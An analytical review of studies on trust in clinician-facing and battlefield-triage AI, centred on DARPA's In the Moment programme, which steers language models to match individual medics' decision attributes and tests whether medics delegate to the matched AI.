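Longoni and colleagues found that people no longer fear uniqueness neglect when an AI only supports a doctor. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) examines in more detail what counts as support. In its two experiments, members of the public in Germany imagined four eye appointments: a diabetes screening, an emergency with a detached retina, a scan to predict disease risk and a glaucoma check-up.

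In the first experiment, 489 people read about a doctor who worked without AI, one whose AI highlighted features in retinal images, or one whose AI also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No AI | AI highlights features | AI also suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the medical decisions | 5.28 | 5.37 | 5.00 |
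| Trustworthiness of the provider | 5.33 | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| Uniqueness neglect | 2.96 | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.55 | 5.62 | 5.42 |

Highlighting features did not measurably reduce trust. Suggesting a diagnosis lowered trust in the decisions and in the provider, and made people worry more that the provider would overlook their circumstances ("uniqueness neglect"). All the differences were small, and the one in willingness to follow the advice could have been due to chance. The difference in uniqueness neglect was no longer significant when the researchers included the 95 people they had excluded for misremembering what the AI did.

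Participants' comments suggested why. Many feared that a tired or hurried doctor would just repeat what the AI had said, and some wanted her to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The second experiment, with 570 people, tested this by varying when the doctor saw the AI's output. When she saw it alongside the images, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the decisions by 0.64 points compared with highlighting alone. The gap shrank to 0.18 points, and was no longer statistically significant, when she assessed the images herself first. The gap in uniqueness neglect also shrank, from 0.67 to 0.18.

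So patients seem to care about who holds real authority, in the sense used in the opening section. The doctor has the right to decide in both versions, but in one of them the AI's suggestion may have influenced her before she formed her own judgement. Participants may have assumed that she would give in to the AI, although the stories left out whether the two agreed.

The participants were about 25 years old on average, around 70 per cent were women, and they were imagining illnesses that mostly affect older people. They also had no information about anyone's priorities, including the doctor's. The experiments suggest that people trust a doctor to consider them as individuals when she thinks for herself, but they do not show whether people would still mind a suggested diagnosis from an AI they knew shared their values.

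### Doctor, teacher, companion

People's reluctance also depends on the machine's role. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, collected in July and August 2023. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that they would use an AI companion for support in day-to-day tasks, discuss a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, let an AI teach their child, and let an AI doctor diagnose them. They were most willing to accept the companion, followed by the mental health chatbot and the teacher, and least willing to accept the doctor.

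The order seems to follow the stakes, but the wording of the questions also contributed. A companion that helps with daily tasks sounds much like an ordinary digital assistant, and the mental health question specified a minor problem, while the questions about the teacher and the doctor had no such qualification. Talking to a chatbot is also not really delegation.

Trust in information found online was the strongest predictor of willingness in all four roles. Optimism and satisfaction with life were weaker predictors, and loneliness was only weakly linked even to wanting a companion. Women were less willing than men to delegate any of the roles, and the gaps were widest in medicine and teaching. After adjustment for these predictors, willingness still differed between countries by nearly 30 percentage points.

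Respondents were not asked whether they thought an AI would share their values, so their answers don't show whether this belief contributed to the large differences between countries. People in one country may expect an AI to reflect their society's priorities, or they may trust the institutions that would run it. Respondents also answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when few of them could have had much experience discussing their health with an AI.

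### Trust in the maker, and who can steer the machine

People who have never seen an AI make a decision may judge it by the company that built it. *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) examined when trust in the maker carries over to the AI. Its four randomised experiments varied whether the maker could steer the system, whether the user could, and how autonomously the system acted.

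Trust in the maker carried over to the AI more strongly when the maker could steer it, and less when the user could steer it or when it acted more autonomously. Suppose the night doctor's hospital buys its triage system from a company she trusts. If the company sets how the system weighs urgency against years of life, her opinion of the company is a reasonable guide to what the system will do. If she can set the weights herself, the company's priorities matter less. If the system can depart from the company's intentions, knowing them is less help in predicting its choices.

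A weaker link doesn't necessarily mean less trust in the AI. Being able to set the weights removes a reason for distrust if a doctor thinks the company cares only about sales, but it removes a reason for trust if she admires the company. It also wouldn't protect her if the company had built a poor forecasting model, because setting the weights correctly doesn't improve the predictions.

Saffarizadeh and colleagues conclude that developers should ask whose goals and values an AI should follow, and move away from aligning every system the same way for everyone. A system that each user can steer could match each user's priorities more closely than a single product could. In a hospital, though, two doctors who set different weights would give the same bed to different patients, and neither patient would have a say in the setting.

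## Battlefield triage: building an AI that decides as a particular medic would

A triage system that each doctor could set to her own priorities would need a way to measure those priorities and a way to make the AI act on them. In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to develop both, and its contractors began work in 2023. The programme focuses mainly on battlefield triage, where a medic has to decide whom to treat first when she can't treat everyone in time.

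### Decisions on which trusted people disagree

DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research proposals, asked for algorithms that could make decisions "human-off-the-loop", with nobody approving or supervising each choice. It limited the programme to decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted people often disagree. Engineers can't judge an AI on such decisions in the usual way, by how often it gives the right answer, so DARPA proposed to judge it by how closely its choices match those of people whom the armed forces already trust.

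DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) traces the idea to medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If it falls within that range, they count it as comparable to a human's. The analogy is limited because the radiologists are all trying to find a real edge, however blurred, while two medics who disagree about whether a wounded enemy should be treated after a wounded comrade may not be estimating the same thing.

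DARPA imagined that a soldier with little medical training could rely on decisions modelled on a group of experienced medics. The commander of a field hospital could instead have a system tuned to her alone, since she would probably have to answer for its decisions. The programme was to match a group in its first phase and an individual in its second. Matt Turek, who ran the programme, rejected fixed settings like those a manufacturer might give a self-driving car, because a commander's intentions change from one situation to the next. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), he said he also expected uses in which people could override the algorithm.

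The call used Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust and treated willingness to delegate as the sign of trust. The preliminary goal for the first phase was for triage professionals to prefer the matched algorithm to an unmatched one 60 per cent of the time. The call gives the second-phase goal as 85 per cent in one place and 80 per cent in another.

### From a medic's answers to an alignment score

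The programme describes each medic by a set of decision-maker attributes. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)* (2025), a set of answers to prospective contractors, defines an attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's difficult decisions. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes recent trials that used four attributes.

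| Attribute | How far the medic... |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | ranks patients by how closely they are connected to her own unit |
| Personal safety | puts her own safety first when triage becomes dangerous |
| Search or stay | looks for more casualties instead of treating those she has found |

To measure an attribute, researchers write questions that people with high and low scores should answer differently. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, gives an example for ingroup bias, an earlier version of affiliation focus. After an attack on a remote base, an army medic has two new patients, a soldier from her unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. Her rules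 of engagement tell her to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. Treating the soldier scores 100 for ingroup bias, and treating the enemy scores 10.

One answer reveals little, because a medic with no loyalty to her unit might still think internal injuries more urgent than a wounded thigh. The researchers therefore need several questions. Suppose a medic answers ten questions like this one and treats the soldier from her unit in nine. Her average is 91, which becomes the target for the AI. The AI then answers a set of questions too, and Adams and colleagues score its answers with a formula that can be written as

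alignment score = 1 − |average attribute value of the AI's choices − target|

A score of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means misalignment. The formula stays in that range only if the attribute values are divided by 100 and the gap is taken as an absolute value. If an AI steered towards this medic's target treats the soldier from her unit in eight cases out of ten, its average is 82 and its alignment score is 0.91. If a baseline AI, which has no target, does so in three cases, its average is 37 and its score is 0.46. These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the published formula.

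In the trials, McVay and colleagues picked the targets most and least similar to each medic's own scores. They then showed her the choices of an AI steered to each target and those of a baseline AI. They describe the alignment score only as the relationship between her answers and the AI's decisions, so they may have calculated it differently.

Soar Technology, a company that DARPA hired to measure attributes, used another score. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, argue that a single average loses too much, since a medic who usually favours saving the most lives will sometimes do otherwise. They represent each person by a probability distribution, which records how often she makes choices of each kind, and compare it with the AI's distribution using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the medic's distribution,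 Q is the AI's and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For the medic who favours her unit in nine cases out of ten, the divergence is about 0.01 from an AI that favours it in eight cases out of ten and about 0.30 from one that favours it in three.

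Both scores can miss disagreement about particular patients. Suppose a medic treats the soldier from her unit in five cases out of ten, whenever his wound is the worse one. An AI that treats him only in the other five cases has the same average and distribution, so it gets a perfect score while disagreeing with her in every case. DARPA anticipated this problem, and its call required the AI to show an attribute in the same contexts as the person it copies.

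In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) presents the alignment score as a way to establish appropriate trust in an algorithm. But the score doesn't measure medical skill, which would need a separate test.

### Steering a language model with descriptions

Most of the programme's published work on matching uses large language models. Retraining a model for each medic would take far more examples of that medic's decisions than anyone is likely to have. The researchers instead put the medic's attributes into the instructions the model receives with each case.

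Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, using 62 scenarios written by cognitive scientists. The scenarios covered six attributes: protocol focus (sticking to the rules), fairness, risk aversion, continuing care (staying with current patients), moral desert (favouring the deserving) and utilitarianism. The researchers labelled most options as high or low on one attribute. They gave the model a description of that attribute and of how people high or low on it behave, and counted how often it chose the option with the matching label.

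They also sampled the model repeatedly, because it can answer the same question differently each time. When aiming for high fairness, they asked five times with the description of high fairness and five times with the description of low fairness. Each answer to the first description added a point to the option it chose, and each answer to the second subtracted one. If three of the high-fairness answers choose a soldier and two choose a civilian, but all five low-fairness answers choose the soldier, the soldier scores −2 and the civilian +2, so the civilian gets treated. Subtracting points corrects for a model's tendency to choose the soldier whatever its instructions.

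The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the target was high and when it was low. All four models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

| Model | No steering (high / low) | Description only (high / low) | Description and repeated sampling (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
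| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |

Descriptions made a large difference for every model except Falcon. For the larger Llama model, five samples with the right description did no better than one, so sampling helped only because the opposite answers were subtracted. The results for single attributes are uncertain because only three scenarios tested protocol focus and six tested fairness.

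The labels are open to question. In one scenario, a medic and an inexperienced colleague receive six casualties. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or take three each, giving the medic's patients a high chance and the colleague's a low one. Hu and colleagues label the split as the risk-averse choice. If the chances are 50 per cent for everyone treated together, and 90 and 10 per cent for the two groups in the split, three patients survive on average either way, but the number of survivors varies less with the split, which supports the label. But a medic who hates to leave anyone with a poor chance might call treating all six together the cautious choice, and an AI that followed the label would then misrepresent her.

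In *DecisionFlow* (2025), a University of Illinois study, Chen, Wang and colleagues report frequent errors in the original scenarios. They revised the scenarios and expanded the set to 200, which people then checked. The researchers tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on this version and took the majority of three answers. It chose correctly 89 per cent of the time for high targets but only 49.5 per cent for low ones. Their method has the model list the relevant facts, weigh them and calculate a score for each action. With this method, accuracy rose to 68 per cent for low targets, compared with 90.5 per cent for high ones. A medic who scores low on an attribute such as fairness may therefore get a less faithful copy than one who scores high.

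### Scoring the options and choosing by arithmetic

A description of "high" or "low" is also too coarse for a medic who scores 60. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the language model only scores the options, and a formula chooses among them. For each attribute, the model reads a definition and five similar scenarios with their scores, then writes out its reasoning and scores every option in the new case. This is called few-shot regression because the model predicts a number from a handful of examples.

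The formula picks the option whose scores lie closest to the medic's target. With two attributes, the distance is

√[(score on attribute 1 − target 1)² + (score on attribute 2 − target 2)²]

and each further attribute adds another squared term. Suppose a medic's target is 0.9 for affiliation focus and 0.2 for merit focus. If the model scores treating a comrade at 1.0 and 0.5, the distance is about 0.32. If it scores treating a stranger at 0.1 and 0.2, the distance is 0.8, so the AI treats the comrade. An engineer can inspect the scores and reuse them for another medic without running the model again.

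Choosing the nearest option works less well for people with moderate scores. If treating a soldier from her own unit scores 100 and treating the enemy scores 10, a medic who chooses the soldier in four of ten cases averages 46. Because 46 is closer to 10 than to 100, the AI would treat the enemy every time. Real scenarios vary more than this, which reduces the problem, and Adams and colleagues note that their method could use a different formula.

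The gains in accuracy were modest. The researchers tested the method on moral questions posted online, where the AI chose between chatbot replies, and on ordinary chatbot answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness. Neither test involved triage. With Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, the method chose correctly on 58.9 per cent of the moral questions, compared with 54.8 per cent for a description in the prompt. On the ordinary answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the figures were 68.4 and 57.2 per cent. The method did about equally well with high and low targets, while AIs steered by description did worse with low ones.

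In their triage study, Adams and colleagues report alignment scores on average 31 per cent better than the baseline's for battlefield scenarios. The baseline had no target, so this comparison shows that steering changes the AI's choices but doesn't measure how faithfully the AI copies anyone. In the recent trials, McVay and colleagues found that steered AIs matched their targets significantly better than baseline AIs did, both on each of the four attributes and when the target combined all four scores of a real participant. This held for more than one language model, including versions of Mistral and DeepSeek.

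### Whether the attributes predict what a medic does

Copying a medic's answers to a questionnaire is useful only if she would act similarly on the battlefield. Cohn and colleagues regard attributes as stable traits that produce different behaviour in different situations. On their account, a medic whose priority is always to save as many lives as possible may first treat the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the critically injured once she has saved enough of the others.

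That may be right, but the same reasoning could explain away almost any inconsistency. If the medic had treated the critically injured first, someone could say that she had a different attribute, or that the situation had brought out the same attribute differently. Researchers can test the account by measuring the attribute first and then predicting what she will do in a new situation.

McVay and colleagues used medics' answers to the written questions to predict how they would behave in a more open and realistic emergency in virtual reality. The programme had planned to adapt a training simulation from Ohio State University. According to the university's *First Responder Virtual Reality Training Simulation*, the original can present up to 32 virtual patients whose pulse, breathing and ability to walk depend on their injuries. A trainee has to find the patients and decide what to do, instead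 of picking from a short list.

McVay and colleagues report that the written assessment predicted the order in which medics treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they tagged them. They also list effects involving proximity and the introduction of a threat. This is the best evidence that the attributes describe more than how medics answer questionnaires. But they give no figures, so the effects could be too small to help much in predicting what a particular medic would do. Virtual reality also can't reproduce the fear of dying, which matters most for the attribute of personal safety.

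Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes were hard to measure. Their early analyses suggested asking each person 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but they used far fewer. A trial with 32 medical staff used about 12 questions per attribute, which the team later judged too few, and found that alignment did not predict trust. A later version cut each scenario to six questions.

The number of questions matters, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a medic favours her own unit exactly half the time, and each question has two options. With 40 questions, she will nearly always favour it in 35 to 65 per cent of her answers. The range widens to 25 to 75 per cent with 12 questions and 17 to 83 per cent with six. The researchers smoothed the answers into a continuous curve, but smoothing can't add information that the answers didn't contain. An AI matched to six answers might therefore largely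 reflect chance rather than the medic's preferences.

Defining the target as a single number for each attribute also caused trouble. Alignment scores mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AIs whose choices the team had designed to match perfectly. The scores spread out when the team used distributions instead.

The attribute for quality of life, which measures how far a medic favours patients likely to recover good functioning, still gave weak results. The team then changed the scoring, which had relied on experts to decide what each answer meant. They had a larger group answer both simple trade-offs and realistic scenarios, and estimated how likely people with a given attribute score were to choose each option. This let them infer a new person's probable score from her choices. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust for quality of life as well. But the team devised this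 method after the old one gave weak results and applied it to the same experiment, so it needs to be tested in a new one.

The list of attributes has also kept changing. Cohn and colleagues began with willingness to deny care, quality of life and success of the mission, then tried maximisation, orthodoxy and sacred values, and later settled on quality of life and the number of lives saved. The four attributes in the trials by McVay and colleagues share none of these names. DARPA told contractors in 2025 that there was no standard set and added, "We need to understand what to align to." The programme has since taken on cyber defence. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the contractor Kitware, describes trade-offs there, between keeping data secret, accurate and available, that may have little to do with loyalty to one's unit.

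### Copying a medic who favours her own unit

The question about the soldier and the enemy raises a moral problem for the whole method. The medic has orders to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. If she favours the soldier because he is in her unit, she breaks those orders, and an AI that copies her will break them too. If the army used the AI in many places at once, it could break them far more often than she could.

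DARPA's main safeguard is to copy only people whom the military already allows to make these decisions. Its 2022 call refers to them throughout as "trusted" humans. On this view, a field hospital commander who hands triage to an AI matched to her adds no new bias, because she would have made the same choices herself. That is a reasonable defence of copying her judgement where the rules leave the choice to her, but a weaker one where she breaks them, since her superiors may trust her without knowing how she treats enemy wounded.

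The programme also has a policy team, drawn from the University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Under the call, the team was to interpret military policy and rules of engagement for the engineers, advise on ethics and law, and draft a certification model to help decide when the armed forces should adopt a triage algorithm. Certification could rule out an AI steered to favour its own side. A medic with strong loyalties would then get an AI that differs from her on one of the attributes the programme matches, and she might be less willing to use it.

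DARPA's podcast page *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) still treats it as an open question whether AI should reflect trustworthy people's morals and ethics. Finding attributes that predict trust can't answer that question. If medics trust an AI more when it puts their comrades first, then affiliation focus predicts trust, whether or not anyone should put comrades first.

Measuring partiality can also help prevent it. An army that scores its medics on affiliation focus learns which of them depart from the rules, and engineers can set a low target for it in every AI. Steering can also make an AI more partial, and Hu and colleagues warn that others could use such methods for malicious ends.

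The objection is stronger for some of the four attributes than for others. Conscientious medics can differ on whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones, and copying either preference seems harmless. Merit focus is more troubling. In another scenario from Adams and colleagues' triage study, one patient set off the bomb that injured the other. The bomber is bleeding heavily from the abdomen, and his victim has a moderately bleeding arm. The baseline AI treats the bomber because his wound is more urgent. The AI steered towards high merit focus treats the victim, and a medic who did the same would be punishing the bomber.

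A medic's concern for her own safety is an odd trait to copy into an AI, because software has no body to protect. The AI would have to apply a cautious medic's limits to the soldier carrying out its orders, who might be willing to take a risk that she would not.

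## Battlefield triage: whether medics delegate to the AI that matches them

An AI that copies a medic's priorities serves DARPA's purpose only if the medic delegates to it more readily than to another AI. DARPA had Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms, and had a separate contractor, CACI International, test delegation (DARPA, 2023). The CACI team, led by Jennifer McVay, found that medics trusted an AI somewhat more when its decisions resembled their own. When medics had to choose between a matched AI and a baseline, they nearly always chose the matched one.

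### The trial with American military medics

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Fifty-two were combat medics, and most of the others were nurses, paramedics, emergency medical technicians or physician assistants. The analysis covers 64 of the 75 participants.

After the attribute questions, each participant reviewed decisions by the AI matched to her, by the AI steered to the target least similar to her, and by the baseline AI. She rated her trust in each separately and also made forced choices about which AI she would rather delegate to.

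| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of trust with alignment on one attribute | 0.22 (63 people, 189 ratings) |
| Correlation of trust with alignment on several attributes | 0.23 (64 people, 256 ratings) |
| Odds ratio for alignment when choosing a delegate | 2.75 |
| Forced choices won by the matched AI over the baseline | 85% |

Alignment was a statistically significant predictor in all three analyses. The 85 per cent also equals the goal Kitware gives for the programme's second phase.

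Two other publications make related claims. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article, reaches the conclusion in its title for decisions on which experts disagree, such as the triage of critical casualties. Summerville, Marti and colleagues had presented a short paper on the idea, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (2025), at a conference in May of that year. Amy Summerville and Alice Leung, who worked on the conference paper, also worked with McVay, so the paper isn't fully independent support for her results.

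### How a weak correlation fits a lopsided choice

A correlation of 0.23 means that alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. This could still be compatible with a preference of 85 per cent, because much of the variation may come from differences between medics, some of whom trust almost any decision-maker while others trust hardly any. When one medic compares two AIs, her general readiness to trust affects both ratings and cancels out.

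Invented ratings from 0 to 10 show how large this effect can be.

| Medic | Trust in the baseline AI | Trust in the matched AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 7 |
| E | 8 | 9 |

Every medic trusts the matched AI one point more, so all five would choose it. Yet across the ten ratings, the correlation between matching and trust is only 0.24, because trust varies much more between medics than between the two AIs. A forced choice also ignores how strong a preference is. Medic A's choice counts as a full vote for the matched AI even though she trusts it very little.

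This probably isn't the whole explanation. Suppose that a correlation of 0.23 described the difference between the matched AI and the baseline, and that ratings were normally distributed. One medic would then rate the matched AI higher than a different medic rated the baseline about 63 per cent of the time. For the figure to reach 85 per cent merely because the same medic rates both, medics' ratings of the two would have to correlate at about 0.9, which is very high for two decision-makers who behave differently.

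Making people choose between two AIs may strengthen their preference for the one that matches them, because they can see a contrast between the AIs' decisions that they could miss when rating each alone. Similarly, Bigman and Gray found that a machine's better surgical record swayed people who compared the machine directly with a doctor, but made little difference to people who rated only one of them.

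The correlation might also be weaker outside the experiment. McVay and colleagues chose the most and least similar targets available, and using extremes usually raises a correlation. A hospital choosing among ordinary products would probably find smaller differences in alignment, and those differences would be less useful for predicting which product its staff trusted.

### A match with one medic or with medics in general

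McVay and colleagues report that the medics' attribute scores varied by less than the difference in alignment between the matched and baseline AIs. Medics might therefore have chosen an AI steered to a typical medic's scores nearly as often as they chose one steered to their own.

The programme's second phase aimed to match AIs to individuals. To test whether individual matching is worth the effort, researchers could offer each medic a choice between an AI matched to her and one matched to a colleague. If medics chose the colleague's AI almost as often, the army could use one system for a whole unit instead of assessing everyone separately.

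The odds ratio is also hard to interpret, because McVay and colleagues say that the odds of choosing the matched AI rise 2.75-fold with each step in alignment but not how large a step is. If it is one standard deviation, the matched AI could easily be two steps ahead of the baseline, which would raise a 50 per cent preference to about 88 per cent. If it is the whole scale from 0 to 1, the matched AI can be at most one step ahead, which would raise a 50 per cent preference to only 73 per cent. To reach 85 per cent, about two-thirds of choices would then have to favour the matched AI even without an advantage in alignment.

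Medics might prefer the matched AI to the baseline because an AI steered towards a target may decide more consistently than one without a target. The AI steered towards the least similar target should also be consistent, but medics' trust still rose with alignment when the analysis included it. Consistency alone is therefore unlikely to explain the trust ratings. However, the 85 per cent figure comes only from choices between the matched AI and the baseline. Asking medics to choose between the two steered AIs would better test whether they wanted a similar delegate or just a consistent one.

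### Agreement and explanations among civilians

A pilot study for the same programme controlled agreement more directly. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 people without medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's online labour market. The University of Massachusetts Lowell ran the study jointly with Soar Technology, which had developed attribute measures for DARPA.

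Participants made decisions in four triage scenarios. They then saw a simulated decision-maker's choice in a similar scenario and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The researchers changed the details of the scenario so that participants wouldn't immediately recognise the choice. For example, if a participant had decided whether to treat a child whose quality of life would improve, the second scenario also included such a child, but with a different injury, cause and gender.

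The simulated decision-maker chose the first option for half the participants and the second option for the other half. Each choice therefore agreed with some people and disagreed with others, which makes it easier to separate the effect of agreement from that of an option's general appeal. The separation isn't complete, because a choice that most people favour will also agree with most people.

When the decision-maker agreed with the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. If half of participants would otherwise have given a certain rating or higher, about 65 per cent would do so with agreement. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 among the Reddit participants and 0.22 among the others, so agreement accounted for at most 5 per cent of the variation in trust in either group.

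Some of even this modest link may come from the questionnaire, which included statements about whether the decision-maker shared the participant's approach, as well as whether it was trustworthy. A participant who noticed that the decision-maker had chosen as she did could agree that it shared her approach without being more willing to rely on it. The study also did not measure delegation, because participants gave ratings and never handed over a decision.

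Smith and colleagues also tested whether explanations increase trust. Some participants could open an explanation by pressing a button, some saw it automatically, and some received none. The odds of a higher rating were 0.64 times as high with no explanation as with the button, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.10).

Their statistical model doesn't support their conclusion that explanations helped most when the decision-maker already agreed with the participant. The model allowed the effect of agreement to differ with the type of explanation, so the figure of 1.87 applies only to people who had the button. Combining the model's published estimates gives the figures for the other groups.

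| Explanation | Odds ratio for agreement |
|---|---|
| Behind a button | 1.87 |
| Shown automatically | 1.97 |
| None | 2.64 |

Agreement seems to have mattered most to people who received no explanation. The 0.64 applies to decision-makers who disagreed with the participant. For those who agreed, the figure is about 0.90, which is almost no effect. If these differences were real, explanations would do more to reassure people about decisions they opposed than to reinforce ones they agreed with. However, the differences between the groups were far from significant (p-values of 0.89 and 0.36), so the pilot doesn't establish either pattern.

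### Whether medics knew they were judging software

The participants' beliefs about the decision-makers affect what the trials can show. According to Defence Connect, a defence news site, Turek planned to show triage professionals decisions by a matched algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human, without telling them which was which, and then ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

McVay and colleagues don't report what they told the American medics. Their paper refers to each agent the medics rated as a "DM", short for decision-maker, which is consistent with Turek's plan but doesn't confirm it. Their design lists only AIs, without the human professional Turek had wanted for comparison, so the results can't show whether the medics would have preferred a colleague to the matched AI.

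The British trial definitely concealed from participants that AI was involved. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the trial, which Dstl ran with DARPA in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. ParaData, a website about Britain's airborne forces, names 16 Medical Regiment among the participants.

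The British team measured merit focus and affiliation focus, as the Americans had, and how much weight each medic gave to patients' quality and quantity of life. In the affiliation cases, the patients had comparable injuries, so urgency couldn't explain a preference for one of them. Participants worked through such cases on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality.

An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or differed. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

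Dstl published its account of the trial in March 2026 without results or the number of participants. Langford wrote in the *UK Defence Journal* that the analysis was still under way. The trial therefore shows that the method can be used with British forces, but it doesn't yet support or weaken the American findings.

Hiding that the decision-maker is an AI affects the two trials differently. Suppose medics trust any decision-maker less once they learn it is software, as people did with the moral advisers in Myers and Everett's experiments. When medics must choose between two AIs, an equal drop in trust for both leaves their preference unchanged. But if they can refuse to delegate, the same drop may lead them to do so. The British question is closer to a real decision to delegate, but the answers depend more on the medics' belief that the lead medic was human.

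An army could hardly maintain that belief in regular use. Researchers could measure how knowing the truth changes medics' answers by asking each medic again after the disclosure, or by telling a randomly chosen half of them at the start. The second method is better because a medic who has just learned that the researchers misled her may refuse to delegate out of annoyance.

### When people can keep the decision

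The American figure of 85 per cent doesn't show how many medics would hand over a decision they could keep. *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, gives some idea of how much this could matter. In an experiment, Lee asked 132 people, mostly recruited from a university, to imagine they were primary care physicians whose clinic could treat only 13 of 20 patients.

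Each patient had scores from 1 to 5 for profit, severity and relationship, meaning how much treating the patient would build a good relationship with the clinic. Participants had to make the total score as high as possible while keeping the relationship total at least 10 points above the profit total. The clinic would lose 10 per cent of its clients for each point short of that target.

After making a selection, each participant met one fictional collaborator, either a human or an automated system. An aligned collaborator's plan had the highest total possible while meeting the 10-point target. A misaligned collaborator's plan had the same total but missed the target. Participants saw the plan's totals but not which patients it included. They could adopt the plan or keep their own.

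| Collaborator | Participants who adopted its plan |
|---|---|
| Human, aligned | 24 |
| Automated, aligned | 15 |
| Human, misaligned | 0 |
| Automated, misaligned | 0 |

None of the 66 people with a misaligned collaborator delegated to it, but this is weak evidence about the effect of shared values. People could reject the plan by arithmetic alone, since comparing the relationship and profit totals showed that it would bring a penalty. Medics have no such scoring rule for deciding between an injured comrade and an injured stranger.

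Of the 66 people with an aligned collaborator, 27 kept their own selection, although the collaborator's plan was the best possible under the rules. One reason is that the aligned collaborators had the task's goals, which not every participant shared. Across the experiment, 42 people adopted goals of their own, and 38 of these put severity first. Several of the 38 said they saw the task as a moral judgement in which the sickest patients should always come first. Putting severity first lowered their scores by an average of about 7 points out of a possible 153.

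An AI that also put the sickest first might have persuaded more of them, though even a perfect match might not have persuaded everyone. Ten participants with aligned collaborators had already found a selection that scored as well as the collaborator's. Five adopted the collaborator's selection and five kept their own.

Lee also examined whether knowing that a collaborator is a machine affects delegation. She reports no significant difference between the 24 people who delegated to a human and the 15 who delegated to automation, but her test left out the people who refused. If participants were divided equally, each group had 33 members, and the difference is just significant under the standard test that includes refusals. In that case, people were more willing to delegate to an aligned human (73 per cent) than to an aligned machine (45 per cent).

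Their reasons had little to do with priorities. Many thought that the human knew more than they did. Some wanted to spare the collaborator's feelings, and a few considered that person's chances of promotion. Participants often expected to discuss the plan with a human, but rarely with an automated system. Today's language models can discuss a plan, so this reason may matter less now. An AI that could answer questions might also have convinced some participants that it shared their priorities, although a convincing answer would not prove that it did.

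If the American medics had refused to delegate as often as Lee's participants refused the aligned AI, fewer than half would have delegated. This comparison is only illustrative, because her participants were not medics and had already done the work themselves. A medic with more casualties than she can treat has a much stronger reason to accept help.

### Trusting an AI when nobody can die

The medics in these trials also risked nothing by trusting the wrong AI. In its 2022 call, DARPA describes delegation as taking a risk when trust outweighs it. On that account, a medic in a simulation can choose an AI she trusts only slightly, because no patient will die if it decides badly and no superior will ask her to justify her choice.

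DARPA anticipated part of this problem in its call, which uses the term "psychological fidelity" for how closely a scenario reproduces the mental processes and stresses of real decisions. Virtual reality can add noise, urgency and the sight of wounds, but the medic still knows that the casualties are simulated.

Medics might be more willing to delegate to an AI when the stakes are real than in a hypothetical scenario. In Hüholt and Szech's experiment on charitable donations, people delegated to an AI slightly more often when the donation was real. A medic who dreads choosing between two wounded soldiers might likewise welcome an AI, whether or not it shared her priorities. Similarity could then matter less to whether medics delegate.

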